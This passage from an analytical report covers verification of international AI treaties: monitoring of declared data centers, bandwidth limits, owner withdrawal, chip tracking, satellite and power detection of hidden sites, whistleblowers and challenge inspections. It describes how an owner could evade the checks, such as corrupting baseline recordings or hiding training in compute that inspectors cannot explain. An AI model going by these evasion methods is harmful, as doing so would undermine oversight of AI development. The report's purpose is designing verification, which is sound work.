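The owner could also corrupt the baseline recordings that set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings, the program stopped detecting one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors could test the program by running some training themselves, but the test would have to resemble the hidden training they feared, because the corrupted program still flagged ordinary training.

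### Making large training runs impractical

Inspectors could limit how fast groups of chips can communicate instead of identifying every job. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow one to the outside. The slow link could carry the text that customers send and receive, but not the large updates that chips exchange when they train a model together.

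If each group had to send 10 gigabytes after every training step, each transfer would take about 28 hours over a link carrying 100 kilobytes a second. The transfers for a run with 10,000 steps would take almost 32 years. Inspectors would have to examine the cables and guard against secret connections, but they would not need to see the owner's code.

But developers can find ways to communicate less. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an informal assessment from 2026, points out that in much modern training, the model spends most of its time attempting tasks, which resembles inference and needs little communication. Its author concluded that the existing prototypes would hardly slow training. For a substantial slowdown, inspectors would have to do at least one of these things:

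- Account for more than 95 percent of the computing.
- Erase the chips' memory every few minutes.
- Re-run outputs so precisely that less than 0.01 percent of the traffic could carry hidden data. Current prototypes leave about 1 percent.

The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards. In a later note, the author was more hopeful and expected some of them within months.

### Disagreements about when the checks could be ready

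| Source | Usable now or soon | Needs more work |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Counting chips and installing cameras, immediately | Most other checks, which need years of research; one design for a secure monitor beside each chip might take less than two years |
| Baker and colleagues | Interviews and whistleblower programs, with little preparation | Chip features, network taps and sensors, which a cheating state could probably get around until research advances |
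| Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* | No reliable check of rules on data center computing | Such checks, which could be possible after five years of serious effort |
| *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* | Mostly existing parts, with the aim of installing them in weeks or months | Building the whole system and testing it against attacks |
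| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* | Removing fast cables and limiting bandwidth, within a year | Showing that the stricter checks work |

Some of this disagreement comes from different ideas of what counts as ready. Scher and Thiergart think more access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors allowed inside can count chips and disconnect cables today, even without secure chips that report on themselves. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions: developers can spread training over small data centers, software progress rapidly reduces the computing needed for a given ability, and the rules have to cover secret military work. An agreement limited to large civilian data centers could be ready sooner.

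The reports are also not fully independent of each other. Aaron Scher helped write the Harack report, and Miles Brundage, who led the AI Assurance Levels proposal, co-wrote both the Harack and Baker reports. Their agreement that checks are possible in principle is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate assessments would be.

Prototypes as of 2026 show that individual parts of a verification system can work, usually on a small scale and with nobody trying hard to defeat them. Nobody has demonstrated a complete system in a large data center. Harack and colleagues think one workable system would need special monitoring hardware in every data center, plus a separate data center, verified by both sides, for analyzing confidential records. Scher and Thiergart think the necessary trusted computing would be hard to achieve.

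In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who is not an expert, suggests that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down, and that better verification would let them start again. A shutdown is much easier to check than a limit on use, because inspectors could seal the power supply and measure whether the building was using electricity without learning anything about the owner's models. But few governments would want to give up all the permitted uses of their chips just to prove they weren't using them for training.

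### What the owner does that soldiers could not

An occupying army could count the 8,000 chips, take them away or cut off their power. If the aim were to stop all AI work at the site, force might be quicker and more reliable than an agreement.

An army would find it much harder to keep the data center running and check that it did only permitted work. Someone has to provide accurate wiring plans, stop servers while technicians install taps, and restart everything afterwards. The owner's engineers then have to keep the original data, label what each part of the record represents, and supply the software versions and other details that inspectors need to re-run a sample. Inspectors in South Africa similarly relied on the enrichment plant's daily operating logs.

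Soldiers could order the engineers to do this work, but they might not notice if the engineers did it badly. Kimpson's experiment suggests that a minute and a half of the wrong activity during a recording could leave a gap in the monitoring. Seizing the servers later would not recover records that nobody had made. An owner who agreed to the checks could sabotage them in the same way, so inspectors would still have to supervise the installation and the baseline recordings. But an innocent owner who wants other governments to believe the result has a reason to make the system work and report faults.

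This advantage is only a prediction from the designs, since nobody has compared forced and voluntary monitoring of an AI data center. It also depends on the owner believing the promise of relief, and Iraq's leaders came to doubt the promise made to them.

### If the owner withdraws

If the owner disconnected the taps, the hashes would stop arriving and the inspectors would know almost at once. They would keep their earlier findings and the old hashes. But the owner would still hold the data behind those hashes, so the inspectors could not examine any period they had not already checked.

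Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself, as North Korea's agreement with the IAEA did.

Suppose that after a long series of clean checks, an observer puts the chance that the data center is breaking the treaty at 0.6 percent. If owners who are cheating are ten times as likely to withdraw from the checks as honest ones, a withdrawal raises the estimate to 5.7 percent. Without new checks, the observer also has to allow for a violation that starts later. If an honest owner has a 2 percent chance of starting one each month, the estimate reaches about 16.5 percent after six months. The earlier checks still give good assurance about the months they covered, but they give less and less assurance about the present.

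Withdrawal also makes cheating faster. An owner hiding a training run in the 10 percent of computing time that inspectors could not explain would need more than five months to reach the treaty limit. Once the inspectors were gone, the owner could use all 8,000 chips and reach it in 16 days. If the other government needs a month to respond, it would act too late to prevent the run.

Withdrawal would be harder if the other side could shut down the owner's chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes a proposal called Plan A, under which American and Chinese inspectors would know where all AI chips are, and the chips would eventually contain software letting either government halt them at any time. If the owner expelled the inspectors, the other government could stop the data center without sending troops.

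The switch would give a government coercive power, but only if the owner had first consented. It would also have to withstand the owner's attempts to disable it, which current chip security cannot guarantee. The owner would risk the rival using the switch in an unrelated dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of such a tool. This would make abuse less likely, but one party's refusal could leave the chips running after a real violation.

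## Finding undeclared compute without a right of entry

Checks on a declared data center can give good assurance about how its owner uses the chips inside, but they reveal nothing about any data center the owner left off the declaration. An owner who is hiding a site won't agree to have it inspected, so consent helps much less with checking that a declaration is complete than with checking that it is correct. Governments therefore have to look for hidden chips mostly from outside.

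*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways of checking compliance with an AI treaty by whose agreement they need. Five need no permission from the suspected state: observation from satellites and aircraft, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. The other five depend on that state admitting inspectors, or on chip makers building in special features.

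How well the first five work depends mainly on the size of the hidden site. Researchers measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would do the same work. How large a site must be to matter depends on the treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that MIRI researchers wrote in 2025, would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, slightly fewer than developers were using in August 2025 for models near the state of the art.

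| Hidden site, in H100-equivalents | Power it draws | Time to reach the draft treaty's limit | Chance of finding it from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 130 MW | About 3 hours | High, even if the owner tries to hide it |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | About 28 hours | Fairly high if the owner makes no effort to hide it |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | 12 days | Much lower |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | 117 days | Very low without an informant |

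Sites in the middle of this range are the hardest problem for a treaty. A site with 1,000 chips could exceed the limit in less than two weeks, but it is small enough for outsiders to miss.

### Counting chips from the factory

Chip accounting starts with the number of AI chips ever made and subtracts those that somebody has traced. The remainder is the most that anyone could be hiding.

*How to Catch a GPU* estimates that there are 20.2 million chips worldwide and finds that public sources identify the owners of 15.7 million. Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million, and smaller or unknown owners hold the rest. According to the paper, researchers could probably trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

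A remainder of a million chips is only 5 percent of the total, but it could fill 100 hidden sites of 10,000 chips each. Ruling out even one such site by counting alone would require a count accurate to about one chip in 2,000. Public figures are far less accurate than that. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* notes that the sales totals come from financial reports and analysts' estimates.

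Concentrated ownership makes chips easier to count. *Hyperscalers control most compute*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, reports that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But a record of who bought a chip doesn't show where it is now. The draft treaty estimates that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and that wide range shows how little the records reveal once chips leave legal trade.

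Governments could do better than public researchers because they can compel sellers and distributors within their borders to hand over complete records. Foreign inspectors could then check a sample. Wasil and colleagues suggest watching customs data for countries that import far more chips than their declared data centers need. For example, if a country declares room for 50,000 chips and imports 80,000, 30,000 would be unaccounted for.

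New chips are much easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. One Dutch company, ASML, builds all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three companies make the fast memory the chips need. The governments that host these companies could track each chip from the factory to its buyer without the consent of the buyer's government. But China has its own chip makers, and outsiders would need China's consent to track their output this way. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips because it would be too large and complex.

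If tracking worked perfectly from tomorrow, the number of missing chips would stop growing, but each one would become more useful. The draft treaty cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 33,000 next year, 11,000 the year after and 3,700 in three years, if each training run lasted equally long. The draft would therefore restrict algorithm research as well as chips. It says such a restriction is "normally a bad idea", but that the chip limits would fail without it.

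### What satellites and power records can show

Public researchers have quickly become better at finding data centers that nobody is hiding. Epoch AI combines satellite pictures with building permits and company documents. Its database covered about 15 percent of the world's AI compute in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, and 44 percent by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. In late November it listed 96 sites, the largest with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

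Epoch AI's list covers 46 percent of the world's compute, but that figure is not the chance of finding a secret data center. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, where companies announce projects and apply for permits. A secret site in a closed country would leave far fewer documents. The other 54 percent is not necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI is still adding sites.

Satellite images are better for watching a known site than for searching a whole country. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 Federation of American Scientists report by a trained image analyst, concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. According to the report, even buildings at sites that large may look too ordinary for analysts to identify without already knowing where they are.

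The best time to look for an undeclared site is during construction, because a large site takes months or years to build but could be used to break a training limit within hours or days of opening. Workers clear the land, lay foundations, put up the steel frame and roof, and then install cooling equipment and electrical substations. Pictures of the foundations can show how many rows of servers the owner plans.

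Outsiders have already caught one company breaking a rule in this way. The AI company xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Photographs taken from a chartered plane in 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. Nobody had to enter the site, but the photographers needed to know its address and be free to fly over it. A government with a secret data center would not allow either.

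*How to Catch a GPU* rates the chances of finding unknown sites higher, at least down to 10 megawatts. A data center of that size can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but may need large cooling towers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so towers beside a small building stand out. In a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, an image-recognition program identified every data center above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones in the sample. At 1 megawatt the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and at 0.1 megawatts it is ordinary air conditioning.

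The two accounts differ partly because recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than searching a country for one. Suppose a program recognizes every large data center but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 ordinary buildings. In a country with one large data center and 500,000 other sizable buildings, it would flag the data center and about 500 of the others. Analysts would need other evidence to narrow the list. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that its 10-megawatt threshold rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

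Heat may help narrow the list, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. A thermal image might show whether a finished building is in use, which an ordinary photograph can't. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish warm areas about 3.5 meters across. The Federation of American Scientists thinks this resolution is probably enough to see useful signs of heat at data centers, but leaves testing to future research.

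Electricity records can also help find undeclared data centers, because a data center's demand stays fairly flat while most commercial buildings use less power at night. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, so a steady load of that size is worth investigating. Smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night, so such a load does not prove there is a data center. A load of 0.1 megawatts would not stand out, because millions of ordinary businesses use about as much. The records also belong to power companies, and a suspected government can usually order those companies not to share them, so outsiders may need spies to get them.

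Better hardware will make all these physical signs weaker. Scher and Thiergart report that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. Together with gains from algorithms, this would cut the power needed for a given ability by a factor of almost five a year. A project that needs 130 megawatts today would need about 27 next year and less than 6 the year after, which is too small for satellites to find reliably. The decline would be slower for a project that had only old chips.

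However, this calculation applies to a fixed level of ability. A secret project that had to keep up with the most capable public models would probably need more compute every year, and Epoch AI reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Outsiders are therefore more likely to detect an attempt to overtake the leading developers than a violation of a treaty that freezes AI at today's level.

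Consent can also make observation from outside more effective, because a government can promise not to interfere with it. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Uppsala University, June 2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 provisions for checking compliance in 33 treaties. Ten forbid interference with satellites and other national technical means, and seven forbid hiding things from them, but all 17 come from agreements between two parties. The MIRI draft would put both promises into a treaty open to every country.

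### People who know about the site

A secret data center needs builders, electricians, cooling engineers, chip suppliers and AI researchers, and any of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues can't say how well whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence would work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

Suppose each person who knows about a site has a one-in-1,000 chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 1,000 people know, the chance of at least one report is 63 percent. If 100 know, it is about 10 percent, and if ten know, it is 1 percent. Whistleblowers are therefore also less likely to reveal a small site, but the chance depends on how many people are involved, not on how much electricity or how many chips the site uses. A violation that needs a large research team could still leak after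 its hardware has become too small for satellites to spot.

To encourage reporting, the draft treaty would require member states to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe travel, and would void contracts that forbid employees to disclose violations. It leaves out cash rewards, because governments might see them as paying citizens to betray their country. Rewards have worked in other settings. Wasil and colleagues describe an American program that gives people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. In one case, three employees shared $83 million for revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing up to $58 billion of customers' money a day.

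People inside a closed state would be harder to protect, because the government can monitor their messages and stop them leaving. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular face-to-face interviews, which would let employees speak without having to make contact themselves. But the suspected government would have to allow these interviews, and it would be unlikely to present staff from a site it denied having.

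Intelligence agencies can recruit sources inside a country without its government's permission. Their findings are less useful for convincing other countries, because an agency can rarely show how it knows something. Informants can also be wrong or dishonest, as some Iraqi defectors were, so a tip about a hidden data center is much more useful if someone can visit the address to check.

### Combining the sources

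None of these sources has a published detection probability for a deliberately hidden site, so any figures have to be illustrative. Suppose satellites have a 40 percent chance of finding a particular site, chip records a 30 percent chance and whistleblowers a 30 percent chance. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.294,

so together they have about a 71 percent chance of finding it. An observer who first thought a hidden site 10 percent likely would lower that estimate to about 3.2 percent if all three found nothing.

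Now suppose the three sources fail in the same cases, so that chip records and whistleblowers reveal only sites that satellites would have found anyway. The combined chance of detection is then 40 percent, and a clean result leaves a 6.3 percent chance that a hidden site exists.

The three sources are probably only partly independent. A small site needs less cooling, fewer chips and fewer staff, so satellites, chip records and whistleblowers all tend to be less likely to reveal it. But cloud cover and poor resolution affect satellites without affecting what an electrician knows. If whistleblowers were independent of the satellites and only the chip records overlapped with the satellites, the combined chance of detection would be 58 percent, and a clean result would leave a 4.5 percent chance of a hidden site. Adding a source that works differently can therefore be more valuable than improving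 an existing one.

The figures also apply to only one size of site. For a much smaller one, the three chances of detection might be 10, 20 and 10 percent. Even if the sources were independent, together they would have only a 35 percent chance of finding it, and finding nothing would lower the observer's estimate that such a site exists only from 10 to 6.7 percent. Outsiders can reasonably be confident that a country has no secret site with 100,000 chips and still have little idea whether it has one with 1,000.

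### Challenge inspections

Once outside sources have identified a suspect address, someone has to find out what is there. A large data center is unmistakable from inside. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for visits to suspect sites by giving each member the "right to request an on-site challenge inspection of any facility or location" in another member's territory.

Governments have been reluctant to use this kind of right. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states don't use formal challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected state. An accuser risks a quarrel with that power and may have to reveal secret sources, which Britain was unwilling to do over German rearmament in 1933. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser also loses credibility, and the accused state may demand a visit in return.

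The MIRI draft treaty on AI would let any member with credible information request a challenge inspection. If the treaty's Executive Council approved, the suspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another member could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. A site with 10,000 chips would have about 1,250 servers if each held eight, and these would be hard to remove in a day under observation.

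But the council can approve a visit only by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. The draft therefore seems to let each of them block an inspection of its own territory, though it is mainly meant to reassure these two about each other. The inspected state also has to approve the inspectors. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries run their own intelligence efforts and receive everything the treaty organization learns, and a blocked visit would itself be evidence.

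The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, unless the council changes the number. At that rate, inspectors would need 25 years to check the 500 false leads in the satellite example. Challenge inspections would therefore be useful for confirming a strong suspicion but not for searching a country.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want inspections that don't require one government to accuse another. They propose a new organization that would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud computing. An anomaly in these data would automatically trigger an inspection. For example, a rule might send inspectors to any undeclared building that draws more than 10 megawatts day and night for a month. A visit would be less of an insult because everyone would know the rule in advance.

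Choosing the trigger is difficult. Suppose a country has 2,000 factories and other sites with steady demand for power, and the rule wrongly flags 1 percent of them each year. The rule would cause 20 unnecessary inspections a year, as many as the MIRI draft allows in total. A rule that is harder to trigger would cause fewer but miss more hidden sites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration and the details of access to future work.

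Automatic triggers would also need the suspected state's cooperation, because much of the data on power and cloud use would come from companies in that state. The state would give binding consent before anyone suspected a particular building. It could still refuse when the inspectors arrived, but it would be breaking a rule it had accepted rather than rejecting a rival's accusation.

### What force would add

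Inspectors could use force to enter a suspected building when the owner refuses. The value of doing so depends on how much they have already learned from the refusal. Suppose satellite pictures and power records suggest a 30 percent chance that a building is a secret data center. If a guilty government would always refuse a visit and an innocent one would refuse one time in five, perhaps because the building is a military base, a refusal raises the chance to 68 percent. Soldiers who broke in could find out whether the building is a data center, which could keep the other government from leaving the treaty or bombing the site by mistake.

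But it would settle the matter only for that building. As in Iraq, inspectors with a right to go anywhere would still need other sources to learn where to start.

An occupying power, by contrast, could seize sales records and question the people who had installed the chips. The Iraq Survey Group learned much of what it knew from seized records and interviews. But nobody could occupy the United States or China to check a data center, and each of these countries would worry most about the other's hidden compute.

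The MIRI draft does allow force short of occupation. Given credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, and usually only after sanctions and other measures, a member could sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or destroy them in a military strike. The member would need to know where the chips are to do any of this. A strike would also destroy evidence of what the site had been doing and whether there were other sites.

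Engineers who would report a secret site to inspectors might also stay silent if they thought a government might respond by bombing their colleagues.
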